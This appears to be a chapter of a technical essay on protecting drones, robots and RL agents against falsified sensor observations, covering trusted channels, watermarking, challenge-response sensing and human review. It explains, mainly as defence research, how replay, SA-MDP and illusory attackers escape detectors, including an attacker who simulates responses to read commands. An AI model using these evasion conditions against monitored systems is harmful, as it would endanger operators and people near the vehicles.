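*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) expresses the condition in terms of *observability*. A plant is observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to determine its complete state. To withstand s false sensors, it must remain observable after any 2s sensors are removed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for an exact estimate of the state when there is no noise.

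Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting for it. By the same reasoning, the defender can detect an attack on s sensors if the plant remains observable after any s sensors are removed. The table gives the largest number of false sensors the defender can handle when each sensor can determine the state by itself.

| Sensors | False sensors it can detect | False sensors it can correct for |
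|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |

The values in the last column must be less than half the number of sensors. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) explains that once an attacker controls half the sensors, more than one state fits the same readings.

#### Sensors that measure different things

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear plants reach the maximum in the last column. Here "almost all" means that if the numbers describing a plant were picked at random, the plant would have zero probability of being an exception. But engineers don't pick these numbers at random, and ordinary vehicles are often exceptions.

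Suppose a delivery robot on a straight track has a satellite receiver and a camera that each measure its position, and a wheel sensor that measures its speed. To correct for one false sensor, the robot has to remain observable after any two are removed, meaning that the remaining sensor's readings over time must be enough to determine its position and speed. The wheel sensor alone fails this condition because it measures how fast the robot is moving but not where it started. If the satellite receiver reports 100 metres and the camera reports 150, and both readings change at the right speed, the robot can't tell which is false. The wheel sensor would help only if the false reading changed at the wrong speed.

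Fawzi and colleagues show how to avoid this problem when a plant has a local controller wired directly to the sensors and a remote supervisor that receives the same readings over an exposed wireless link. They prove that, under mild conditions, the designer can choose the local controller's rule so that the supervisor can correct for the largest possible number of false sensors, while still choosing almost freely how quickly the plant settles.

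For example, if the local controller of the robot on the track always drives it back to the middle, and accelerates harder the further away it is, then changes in the robot's speed reveal its position. The wheel sensor therefore provides information about position, which it didn't before. But the method depends on the local controller receiving true readings, so it extends the benefit of one trusted link but can't replace that link.

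The same proof also shows how much a trusted sensor helps. An attacker who can't alter that sensor can make two states look alike only if both already give the same readings on it. If the trusted sensor can determine the whole state by itself, no two states give the same readings, and it doesn't matter how many other sensors are false. One trusted camera would therefore solve the robot's problem, but a trusted wheel sensor would not, because it gives the same reading wherever the robot started.

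#### Finding the false sensors

Fawzi and colleagues find the true state by looking for the smallest set of false sensors that could explain all the readings. They prove that no other method can correct for more false sensors, but the search can take a very long time. If up to nine of 20 sensors may be false, there are about 432,000 sets to consider.

Their faster method minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For three altimeters that read 40, 41 and 90 metres, this gives the median, 41. The average would be 57, and an attacker who controls one reading can shift the average by any amount.

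The faster method sometimes fails where the exhaustive search would succeed, because it works only if no group of s sensors accounts for half or more of the total difference between any two states. An altimeter that reports in centimetres, used with two that report in metres, would count 100 times as much as either of them, and a false reading from it would outweigh both. Converting the units fixes this case, but a sensor that is naturally more responsive than the others can cause the same problem.

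A defender who knows the true state can identify the false sensors by calculating what each sensor should have reported. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) proves that, in linear systems, finding the state and identifying the false sensors are possible under the same condition. So a drone with enough sensors to identify the false ones also has enough to keep flying without them. The paper extends the condition to attackers who also control some of the actuators. The defender must then work out the state without knowing what the attacked actuators are doing, so the remaining sensors have to provide more information.

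#### What the condition leaves out

These results assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic because gaining control of a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state, and an attacker has little reason to give up that control.

They also assume that the attacker must defeat each sensor separately, so three satellite receivers that all accept the same spoofed signal count as only one.

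Most drones and robots also have nonlinear dynamics. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition to nonlinear systems by requiring that, after any s sensors are removed, the remaining readings over a fixed period still distinguish any two states.

Before relying on a trusted sensor, a designer should also check how strongly the important parts of the state affect its readings, because observability is a yes-or-no property that doesn't measure this. In the usual linear approximation of CartPole, the cart's position over time is enough to determine the whole state, because the leaning pole pushes back slightly on the cart. The pole's angle is not enough, because the pole behaves the same way wherever the cart is. By this test the cart is the better channel to protect, but protecting it was nearly worthless in the experiment, because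 a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can't work out the state from a series of positions. On a real cart, a little friction or sensor noise would also hide the pole's effect, which is less than 1 per cent.

### Inertial sensors

An accelerometer measures changes in speed and a gyroscope measures rotation. Neither needs a signal from outside the vehicle, so spoofed satellite signals can't alter their readings. This makes them good candidates for a trusted channel.

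An attacker can still use sound to interfere with the small accelerometers in drones and phones. These sensors contain a tiny mass on springs, and loud sound at the right pitch can make the mass vibrate and cause false readings. The attacker needs to get a sound source close enough to the drone, which is harder than overpowering a faint satellite signal. Padding around the sensor and a filter on its output make the attack harder still.

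Drift is usually the bigger limitation. To get a position from an accelerometer, the drone has to add up its readings twice, and a small constant error b grows into a position error of

½ b t²

after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position is off by half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

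A spoofer who moves the reported position by 50 metres in one second therefore gets caught at once, but one who moves it by 18 metres over a minute could stay within the accelerometer's error. An accelerometer also can't reveal a constant position error present at take-off. It works best alongside a source of true position, even one available only occasionally, such as a landmark the drone passes every minute. Each fix resets the drift and limits how far an attacker can move the reported position before the next fix.

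### Authenticated signals and signed data

Cryptography can protect a channel that the attacker can reach. A satellite system can add authentication data to its broadcasts so that a receiver can check that a message came from the satellites and that nobody has changed it. Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, does this with OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). A spoofer who invents a message can't produce valid authentication data for it.

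However, a receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times as well as the messages' contents. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a small delay, leaving the authentication data intact. A delay of 100 nanoseconds adds 30 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite. To detect the attack, the receiver needs other evidence, such as a mismatch with its own accurate clock or an unusual jump in signal strength. Authentication also does not prevent jamming.

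Designers can use the same technique inside a vehicle or plant. A sensor with a secret key attaches a short code to each reading, and the controller rejects any reading whose code doesn't match. An "attack on a sensor", as Fawzi and colleagues point out, can mean an attack on either the device or its link to the receiver, and signing protects only the link.

Signatures alone would not have stopped Stuxnet's replay, because the signature on an old reading is still valid. Each signed reading would also have needed a counter or timestamp, and the program that checked the signatures would have had to run somewhere Stuxnet couldn't alter it.

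Signing camera images would not protect against a pedestrian projected onto a road, because the camera would sign a genuine image of the projection. Nor would an authentication code protect against sound that shakes an accelerometer, because the reading is already false when the sensor attaches the code.

### Reward as a trusted channel

If an agent receives its true reward and the attacker can't alter it, the reward is a trusted channel too. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, built a detector on this assumption. It uses the *advantage*, the difference between how well a step turned out and how well the agent expected things to go:

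A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received, V(s) is the total future reward the agent expects from state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the lava world, an agent that believes it is next to the goal expects a reward of 1. If it steps forward and reaches the goal, r is 1, no further reward follows, and the advantage is zero. If the attacker has misled it and it steps into the lava, r is −1 and the advantage is −2. This signal is very clear, but the agent receives it only after stepping into the lava.

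The agent in this design has two policies, one for normal conditions and one for attacks. A master component chooses between them based only on the advantage. Havens and colleagues argue that this design is harder to defeat than Lin and colleagues' frame predictor, which a series of believable frames might fool. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to keep showing the agent states in which it expected rewards as bad as those it was getting. Havens and colleagues think this may be infeasible, but an illusory attacker could try it by reporting difficult conditions, such as a strong headwind, that would explain a poor result.

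The full system was tested on a simulated pole-balancing task with attacks that lasted 5,000 steps, each followed by 10,000 steps without an attack. The master started with two untrained policies and no information about when the attacks occurred. After some initial learning, it used one policy during attacks and the other at normal times, with few exceptions.

The test is weak. The attacker shifted the observations by random amounts within fixed limits and did not try to find the most harmful shift or avoid detection. The master needed long attacks to learn from, and a deployed drone might not survive them. The task also gives the same reward at every step until the pole falls, so until then only the value estimates can change the advantage, and the agent computes those from the falsified observations. Some of the master's success may therefore have come from odd-looking observations rather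 than from the reward.

In a separate experiment, Havens and colleagues replaced the master with an oracle that always knew whether an attack was happening. The results show how much a perfect alarm would help an agent that is still learning. In later tests without any attack, an ordinary agent trained with attacked and normal periods of about 200 steps each earned only 47 per cent of its normal reward, because the false observations had spoiled what it learned. The agent with two policies and the oracle earned 99 per cent.

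Even a late reward can be useful after deployment. A delivery company can ask the customer to confirm that the parcel has arrived, and a spoofer who deceives the drone can't forge that confirmation. This check won't save the first drone, but several missing confirmations on the same route would be a good reason to check that route for spoofing.

### Sensor fusion in vehicles

Self-driving cars and drones usually combine several sensors into a single estimate, a process called *sensor fusion*. Fusion makes the estimate more accurate when no sensor is under attack, but it can also carry an attacker's error into the result.

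Suppose a drone combines a satellite position with a standard deviation of three metres and a camera-based position with a standard deviation of six metres. The usual method weights each position by the inverse of its squared standard deviation, so the satellite position counts for 80 per cent. If a spoofer shifts the satellite position by 50 metres, the combined position shifts by 40 metres.

The drone can easily detect this attack if it compares the two positions before combining them. Their difference normally has a standard deviation of about 6.7 metres, and 50 metres is more than seven times that. At the threshold used in the section on alarms (3.9 standard deviations), the check would ignore differences below about 26 metres. An attacker who knew this could still move the combined position by about 21 metres. With only two sensors, the drone could detect a disagreement but not identify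 which sensor was wrong.

The comparison also fails if one falsification affects both sensors in the same way. Many cars combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If the shape and surface of a single object mislead both detectors, the comparison finds no disagreement. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of attacks on such combined systems through physical changes to the scene, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* by Cao and colleagues and another by Abdelfattah and colleagues.

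The two sensors may work on different physical principles, but they observe the same object, and neural networks interpret the readings of both. They are therefore closer to one independent sensor than to two. A third source would be more independent if it didn't rely on recognising the object, such as a simple rule that the car brakes for anything solid in its path.

### What protection costs

Comparing exposed sensors requires extra hardware. A drone needs three position sensors to correct for one false one and five to correct for two, and no single route of attack can be allowed to reach more than one of them. Each added sensor increases weight, wiring and power consumption, which shorten the drone's flights or reduce the parcel weight it can carry. One well-protected position sensor could do the same job, but the drone's position estimate would then depend entirely on that protection.

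Added sensors also have to agree with each other when there is no attack. If the clocks of two position sensors differ by 0.2 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres a second gets two correct readings three metres apart. The designer has to synchronise the sensors and measure exactly where each one sits on the frame. Any remaining error either causes false alarms or forces the designer to raise the detection threshold, which lets an attacker falsify readings by a larger amount without being detected.

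As the CartPole results showed, the designer also has to train the policy to use the trusted channel, which requires training attackers to test it against during training. In the published version of *Illusory Attacks*, training one illusory attacker took 10 hours for the two simpler tasks and 20 hours for the running and hopping robots, on a single graphics card. The designer would have to repeat at least part of this work after changing which sensors are protected.

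Some trusted information is easy to obtain. The drone already has a record of the commands it has sent to its motors. According to the workshop paper, a robot's internal logs are another record that an attacker may be unable to reach. A designer can store these records where the software that handles cameras and radio signals can't write to them. The drone can then use its commands to check whether its observations respond to what it has just done, although the commands don't reveal its position.

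## Acting to test whether the observations respond

A drone's record of its own commands helps expose false observations only if the attacker could not have predicted those commands. Suppose an attacker replays yesterday's readings to a drone whose policy always gives the same command for the same reading. The drone then repeats yesterday's commands, and every replayed reading follows correctly from the command before it. A world model detects no inconsistency, except perhaps a jump where the recording begins. The drone can break this match by making small random moves and checking whether its observations respond to them.

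### Physical watermarking

Mo and Sinopoli proposed this defence against replay attacks in 2009, and it is now called *physical watermarking*. It works like this:

1. The controller calculates its usual command from the latest observation.
2. It adds a small random number, the *watermark*, from a private generator.
3. The plant responds to the combined command.
4. The detector predicts the next observation from the combined command and computes the residual.
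5. The detector raises an alarm if the residuals stay larger than normal over many steps.

Genuine readings respond to today's watermark, while recorded readings respond to the one in use when the attacker made the recording.

A small example shows how much difference this makes. Let x be a drone's sideways distance from its route, which changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

where u is the command and w is a random disturbance, such as wind, with a variance of 1. The controller steers back towards the route with the command uₜ = −k xₜ + φₜ, where φ is a watermark with variance q. The detector knows the watermark and includes it in the prediction, so in normal flight the residual is just wₜ and its variance is 1.

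Now the attacker replays a recording x′, made with an earlier watermark φ′ and an earlier disturbance w′. The detector predicts (a − k) x′ₜ + φₜ, but the next recorded value is (a − k) x′ₜ + φ′ₜ + w′ₜ. The residual is therefore

w′ₜ + φ′ₜ − φₜ

These three terms are independent, so their variances add up to 1 + 2q. Without a watermark, q is zero and the variance stays at 1, so the replay passes. With q = 0.5, the variance doubles. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for systems with several sensors and shows that it holds approximately for nonlinear ones.

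The watermark also pushes the drone around when nobody is attacking it. If the controller keeps the drone stable, the variance of its distance from the route is

(1 + q) / (1 − (a − k)²)

With q = 0.5, this variance rises by 50 per cent and the typical distance from the route by 22 per cent. These increases apply to every flight because the drone can't predict when an attack will begin.

The table shows how many steps the detector needs to catch 95 per cent of replays with a 3 per cent false-alarm rate, if it makes one decision based on the average squared residual.

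| Watermark variance q | Residual variance under replay | Rise in state variance | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 10% | 750 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 25% | 150 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 100% | 20 |

A drone that flies at 15 metres a second and checks its position every second would travel about 750 metres during the 50 steps needed at q = 0.5. Halving a weak watermark nearly quadruples the number of steps, and at q = 0.05 the detector would need about 2,700.

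### Attackers who read the commands

An attacker who can read each command doesn't need a recording. It can simulate the drone's response and report

x′ₜ₊₁ = a x′ₜ + uₜ + w′ₜ

The command uₜ already contains today's watermark, so the false reading responds to it correctly. The residual is w′ₜ, which has variance 1, so the detector raises no more alarms than usual. A stronger watermark would make the drone fly worse without exposing this attacker. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved the same limit for test signals in linear plants.

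The attacker does need an accurate simulation. If the simulation underestimates the effect of each command by 10 per cent, a tenth of every watermark remains in the residual. With q = 0.5, this raises the variance by only about half a per cent, but the defender has recorded the watermark and can check whether the residuals correlate with it. This check would take roughly 3,000 steps at the detection and false-alarm rates in the table.

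Watermarking works only if the attacker cannot predict the random commands, read them on their way to the motors, or measure their effects by other means. For example, a spoofer that tracks a drone by radar can observe the drone's random movements and add them to the false position.

### Choosing the strength of the watermark

*An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice of watermark strength as an optimisation problem that balances detection against control performance. Aftabi and colleagues calculated such watermarks for a small electric motor. The watermark's variance could be 0.87 square millivolts if the designer let the control cost double, but only 0.043, one-twentieth as much, if the cost could rise by just 5 per cent. The increase in cost is proportional to the variance, as in the drone example.

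Aftabi and colleagues tested a simple rule, meant to save effort, that strengthens the watermark only when the detector finds evidence of a replay. They found it slow or unreliable under attack. A weak watermark produces little of that evidence, so it stays weak.

DynaMark uses reinforcement learning to set the watermark's strength at each step, based on the latest reading and the detector's estimated probability of an attack. It earns reward when that probability is close to 0 or 1, and loses reward for strong watermarks and for moving the machine off its normal path. In tests on a software copy of a Siemens machine-tool controller, the attacker began replaying old readings and reversing the commands to the machine halfway through each 1,200-step run.

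They also trained versions with different limits on the watermark's variance and with parts of the reward removed. The table gives the deviation from the normal path relative to the standard version.

| Version | Deviation without attack | Average delay (steps) | Steps with an alarm during attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 69% |
| Limit 0.25 | 0.4 | 16.5 | 25% |
| Limit 4 | 15 | 1.0 | 85% |
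| No reward for detection | 0.06 | 9.3 | 5% |
| Reward for detection only | 99 | 0 | 99.8% |

Raising the limit from 1 to 4 made the machine deviate 15 times as much, but the first alarm came no earlier. The longer delays varied widely between training runs, and the 16.5-step figure has a standard error of about 10.

The delays were short largely because the simulated machine had very little noise. By the formula from the drone example, even the weakest fixed watermark in the study would raise the residual variance about 16-fold during a replay. A drone in gusty wind would need a far larger random movement to produce the same increase.

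In a more realistic test on a physical motor, the detector's estimate reached 1 within five samples of the start of a replay. That is surprisingly fast. The strongest watermark reported for normal motion would raise the residual variance by only about 20 per cent, and a rise that small would usually take hundreds of samples to confirm. The quick alarm may have come from a stronger watermark after the attack began or from the jump at the start of the recording.

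The attacker in these tests could intercept the commands to the machine, so it could have read the watermark. But it was modeled as replaying a recording, so the tests don't show how well DynaMark would work against an attacker that simulates the machine's response.

Some designs use alternatives to adding random noise to the commands. According to Aftabi and colleagues' survey of earlier work, one scheme watermarks the sensor readings and removes the watermark at the other end of the link. This need not disturb the machine, but like a digital signature it protects only the link. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) proposes feeding the controller's own state estimate back into the command after a random delay, and suggests that this could beat added noise on detection and performance. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues describe a *moving target*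 approach, in which the defender changes the system's dynamics so that an attacker's simulation goes out of date unless the attacker can learn the changes as fast as the defender makes them.

### A learned watermark for a robot with a camera

Most watermarking research assumes a few sensor readings and a known formula for how they change. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated robot arm controlled by a neural network. The robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The attacker replaced the images from the robot's depth camera with a recording.

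Their detector compresses each image into 64 numbers and uses a world model to predict how these will change over the next four frames, given the watermarked commands. A second learned policy chooses the strength of the watermark. Its training included penalties like DynaMark's and another for bringing the robot too close to the human arm.

| Result | No watermark | Learned watermark |
|---|---|---|
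| Replays detected only after they began | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| False alarms in runs without an attack | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Median delay | – | 1.23 seconds |

In the remaining attacked run, the detector raised a false alarm before the replay began. The median delay is about 37 camera frames. In that time, the arm would move about 17 centimetres at 14 centimetres a second, its average speed at the end of attacked runs without an emergency stop.

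The zeros in the first column show that this detector needs a watermark, but not that every other detector would have missed the replays without one. This detector uses the strength of the watermark to calculate how much a replay should enlarge the residuals. With no watermark, the expected increase is zero, so by this formula the detector's estimate of the probability of an attack never changes, whatever the camera shows.

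False alarms in a fifth of normal runs are too many for most uses. The delivery company with 1,000 flights a day would have about 200 a day. The true rate is uncertain, because six false alarms in 30 runs could reflect a rate anywhere from about 8 to 39 per cent. Parameshwaran and colleagues expect better image predictions to lower the false alarm rate.

The robot also had trusted sensors in its joints. A designer could compare the arm's position in the image with the position the joint sensors measure, and might catch many replays without a watermark. The experiment doesn't include this comparison, so it doesn't show how much the random movements add when trusted sensors are available.

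### Challenge-response sensing

An *active sensor* sends out a signal and measures what comes back. For example, a drone's radar altimeter sends a radio pulse towards the ground and calculates the drone's height from the time the echo takes to return. A spoofer can deceive the altimeter by transmitting false echoes.

PyCRA, a challenge-response scheme from 2015, tests for spoofed signals by switching off the sensor's transmitter at random moments while the receiver keeps listening. The echo should then disappear, so if the receiver still picks one up, someone else must be transmitting.

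This test doesn't require the drone to move or to have a world model, but the drone loses some readings. If the altimeter skips a random 5 per cent of its pulses, it checks for a continuous spoofer once every 20 pulses on average, and the drone gets no height reading each time. Long or frequent gaps can make a fast-moving vehicle lose control.

The test catches only attackers who can't react in time. If the receiver samples every ten microseconds and the spoofer needs two microseconds to notice the silence and stop transmitting, the false echo will usually be gone by the next sample. Faster sampling helps, but a spoofer with faster electronics can again stop in time.

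An attacker can also wait for each genuine pulse and send back a delayed copy. The attacker then falls silent whenever the altimeter does, and so passes every challenge. Changing the pulse's shape at random doesn't help either, because the attacker can copy each new shape it receives. However, the copies can't arrive before the pulse has had time to reach the attacker's equipment and return.

Cameras and satellite receivers don't send out a signal, so this method can't test them. To test its satellite position, a drone has to change something else, usually its own movement.

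### Probing an illusory attacker

Illusory attacks are much harder than replays to expose by probing, because the attacker receives the agent's actions. If the agent makes a random turn, the attacker can report the correct result of that turn in the false world. In a perfect illusory attack, this works for any test action, however unpredictable, because the false observations follow the environment's real transition function.

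Probing can sometimes end such an attack without exposing it. Suppose the agent in the lava world is in the middle of the bottom row, while the attacker reports the middle of the top row. The agent tests its observations by trying to move down. If bumping into the outer wall has no effect, the agent stays where it is, but the attacker has to report a move from the top row to the bottom row. The reported position is now correct, although the agent has found no evidence of an attack.

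An agent can expose an illusory attack only if it has a trusted channel or the attacker's model contains an error. With a trusted channel, it should choose actions whose effect on the trusted readings depends on whatever the attacker may be falsifying. For example, a drone with a trusted downward distance sensor learns much more about its position by flying across the edge of a tall building than by flying in a small circle over flat ground, because the distance should change suddenly at a known place.

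*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) shows how large an error in the attacker's model must be for an agent to detect the attack when the agent has no world model but has learned how much future reward to expect. The attacker first watches the system to learn its dynamics, then takes control of it and feeds the agent simulated observations.

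For each state s and action a, the agent averages the deviation

d = Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward it expected after taking a in s, and the other symbols mean the same as in Havens and colleagues' advantage formula. If the agent's values are off by at most ε, the average deviation without an attack can't exceed (1 + γ)ε in the long run, so the agent raises an alarm above that level.

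Rani and Franceschetti prove that this rule guarantees detection without false alarms only if the attacker's error shifts the expected value of every state and action by more than 2(1 + γ)ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the alarm threshold is 0.19 and the attacker's error must shift every value by more than 0.38. They also show that the agent's training time must grow in proportion to the time the attacker spends learning.

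The condition covers every state and action because the proof allows the agent to follow any policy, including one that keeps to states and actions where the attacker's model is accurate. An agent that chooses its tests deliberately should be able to do better. Rani and Franceschetti's attacker can only watch, so it knows least about actions the agent rarely takes. For an action it has never observed, their learning method treats all outcomes as equally likely.

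A drone could reserve an unusual manoeuvre, such as a tight climbing spiral, for testing. Its designer would record the drone's normal response somewhere nobody could observe it. Each public test makes the manoeuvre less useful by giving the attacker another example to learn from. An attacker who knows the drone's physics may also predict the response well enough to fake it without ever seeing the spiral.

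### Policies that gather information

An *information-gathering policy* gives up some immediate reward to reach places where the true and false worlds would look different. In the workshop paper's landmark gridworld, the agent could walk to where it can see the walls before relying on the landmarks. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend such policies but don't include one in their experiments. They cite VariBAD, a 2020 method by Zintgraf and colleagues for *Bayes-adaptive* reinforcement learning.

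A Bayes-adaptive agent treats which world it is in as an unknown part of the state. It assigns a probability to each possible world, updates these probabilities after each observation, and considers how much future observations could improve its later decisions. Calculating this exactly is usually impossible because there are too many possible sequences of beliefs. VariBAD approximates the calculation by training on many related tasks. One network condenses the agent's experience into an estimate of the current task, and the policy uses that estimate and the current state to choose actions.

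The one-step example from the section on undetectable attacks shows when a test is worth its cost. An agent that trusts its sensor earns an average of 1 without an attack and 1/6 under a perfect illusory attack. If it ignores the sensor, it earns 2/3 in both cases. Suppose it can first visit a trusted checkpoint that reveals whether an attack is under way, at a cost of c. It then trusts the sensor only when there is no attack, and earns

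(1 − q) × 1 + q × 2/3 − c = 1 − q/3 − c

where q is now the probability of an attack. The table compares this with the better of the two choices available without the checkpoint.

| Probability of attack | Best choice without checkpoint | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Trust the sensor | 0.005 |
| 10% | Trust the sensor | 0.05 |
| 40% | Either | 0.20 |
| 90% | Ignore the sensor | 0.03 |

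Visiting a checkpoint is most useful when the agent is unsure whether to trust its sensor. A delivery drone should seldom detour to check its position on a route where spoofing is rare, but it might do so on every flight near a border where spoofing is frequent.

Without a trusted checkpoint, even a Bayes-adaptive agent can't improve its estimate of q during a perfect illusory attack, so it can only choose whether to trust or ignore the sensor.

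An attacker who notices the drone heading for a checkpoint may also stop falsifying the drone's position. But the attacker then has to bring the reported position back to the true one, and the drone may detect that correction as a jump or a slow drift. If the drone checks at unpredictable times, the attacker has less time to hide the correction.

The agent learns which tests are useful from the attacks its designer includes in training, so it may learn to look in places that a different attacker would leave untouched. If attacks are much more common in training than on real routes, it will also make too many detours.

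## Asking a human supervisor

A drone can also send its observations to a person and ask whether they look real. Many robots and drones already work under human supervision, so this check may need no new hardware. People know how ordinary objects behave, and they are rarely misled by the pixel changes that mislead a neural network. But people are slow, they raise many false alarms, and a false scene that behaves normally can deceive them too.

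### Neural and semantic attacks

In their workshop paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues distinguish two ways of attacking an image. A *neural attack* alters the network's output without changing what a person would recognise in the picture. A *semantic attack* changes what the picture shows. For example, to make a delivery drone fly into a power line, a neural attacker could add a faint pattern that stops the network from recognising the line, while a semantic attacker could show the line ten metres further left than it really is.

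A person who looks at the picture with the faint pattern still recognises the power line, but has no reason to suspect an attack because the picture looks normal. The only clue is that the drone is flying straight at an obstacle in plain view. A supervisor who is supposed to catch neural attacks therefore needs to know what the agent is about to do as well as what it observes.

Semantic attacks are the greater danger for a human supervisor. An attacker can't learn to fool a person by trial and error, as the SA-MDP attacker does with a policy, because nobody will answer thousands of test questions. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest using general knowledge about objects instead:

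1. The attacker describes the scene as a list of objects, each with a fixed type and with properties that can change, such as position and speed.
2. It alters these properties only in ways that physics allows. A car may appear in a different lane, but it has to stay a car.
3. It renders the altered scene as a camera image and sends that to the agent.

The workshop paper argues that people are unlikely to suspect such a scene, but doesn't test this. The published version of *Illusory Attacks* tests it in a small study, using simple simulations instead of camera scenes.

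### The study with ten students

Franzmeyer and colleagues recruited ten graduate students who did not know the purpose of the study. Each student worked alone through a slide show for about 15 minutes. After watching a normal video of each task, the students judged 18 clips of Pendulum, each 100 frames long, and 24 clips of CartPole, each 10 frames long. Each task had six clips without an attack, six under the SA-MDP attack and six under an ε-illusory attack. CartPole also had six under the minimum-norm (MNP) attack. All the attacks had a budget of 0.2.

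For each clip, the students decided whether the system was the same as the one in the introductory video. The question did not mention attacks, since that might have made the students look for them. The table gives the percentage of clips they marked as different, which Franzmeyer and colleagues counted as suspicious.

| Clips | Both tasks | Pendulum | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.2 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
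| SA-MDP | 81.4 | 96.3 | 66.7 |
| MNP | 83.3 | – | 83.3 |
| ε-illusory | 32.4 | 37.0 | 27.7 |

The students clearly noticed the SA-MDP and MNP attacks. They flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal clips, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

The study was too small to rule out that people have a modest ability to detect illusory attacks. Its percentages fit answers from nine students, not ten. Nine students judging six clips give 54 answers, and 17 of 54 is 31.5 per cent, which no whole number out of 60 produces. With 54 answers per task, the true flagging rate for illusory attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points below the rate for normal clips to 11 points above it. The published error margins don't help measure this uncertainty, because each is one-third of its percentage.

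The conditions were also hard for the students. Ten frames of CartPole cover a fifth of a second of simulated time, too short for a slow inconsistency to show. The students had no training, and few people have much experience with poles balanced on carts, whereas a drone supervisor knows what streets and buildings look like. The illusory attacker in this study had an extra penalty, apparently on its largest single departure from normal motion, so its clips may have looked smoother than the attacks in the automated tests.

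The students' most important limitation was that they had only the attacker's falsified video and nothing to compare it with, and more practice would not change that. In a perfect illusory attack, the false observations have normal statistics, so even an expert with unlimited time would do no better than chance.

### What one flag is worth

The value of a flag depends on how much more often people flag attacked clips than normal ones. For the SA-MDP attack, people flagged 81.4 per cent of attacked clips and 34.2 per cent of normal ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.4. If a company puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, a flag raises it to only about 2.3 per cent. For an illusory attack, the ratio of the two rates is 0.95, so a flag leaves the chance at about 1 per cent.

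Several reviewers can do better than one. If three people judge independently and all flag the clip, the chance of an SA-MDP attack rises from 1 to 12 per cent. In practice they would probably make some of the same mistakes, because a normal clip that looks odd to one person tends to look odd to the others. Even three flags would not help detect an illusory attack.

Reviewing everything would also be slow. The students spent about 21 seconds on each clip, so reviewing one clip from each of the delivery company's 1,000 daily flights would take about six hours. It would produce about 340 false flags. The automated detector in the same paper caught every SA-MDP attack on these two tasks at this budget, with false alarms in about 3 per cent of normal episodes. The comparison is not quite fair because the detector used whole episodes rather than clips, but it gives little reason to use people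 as general-purpose detectors.

### Comparing the camera picture with a map

People do better when they have a second, independent view. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) proposed that operators help detect GPS spoofing by comparing a drone's camera picture with its position on the map. If the camera shows a coastline and the map shows the drone over a city centre, something is wrong with the position.

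The team tested this in a simulator with 36 participants. Each flew two 18-minute missions, one with three drones and six spoofing warnings, and the other with six drones and nine warnings. The participants also had to steer the drones around danger zones and count road intersections in the camera images. Each spoofing attack turned a drone at least 30 degrees off course, and a warning followed 10 to 20 seconds later. About half of the warnings were false. After a warning, the participant could compare the camera images with the map and, if the drone seemed to be under attack, take control and send it home.

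The participants recognised 78 per cent of the attacks and dismissed 84 per cent of the false warnings, without formal training in the task. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) analysed 641 of these comparisons to find out what people looked at.

| What participants compared | Share of comparisons | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
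| Terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks, such as unusual buildings | 17.0% | 19.3% |

The participants had a chance of detecting the attack because the attacker could change the reported position but not the camera picture. Their job was to compare the exposed position channel with the trusted camera channel. An attacker who controlled both could show pictures that matched the false position, and the operator would be no better off than the students.

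By the same calculation as before, an operator's verdict of "attack" multiplies the odds of a real attack by 78 / 16, or about 4.9. If the delivery company sent its 30 daily false alarms and its one real alarm to operators with this accuracy, they would dismiss about 25 of the false alarms. Real attacks would then make up about 14 per cent of the remaining alarms, up from 3 per cent before review. But the operators would also dismiss about one real attack in five.

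Those figures are probably optimistic for a real company. The simulated attacks were sudden, and a spoofer who bent the route by a few degrees at a time would be harder to notice. The warnings also told participants when and where to look. Half the warnings in the experiment were correct, whereas 97 out of 100 at the delivery company would be false alarms.

### Workload and trust

*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) describes the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people who have experienced repeated false alarms respond more slowly to real ones or are reluctant to believe them. A high workload makes the effect stronger.

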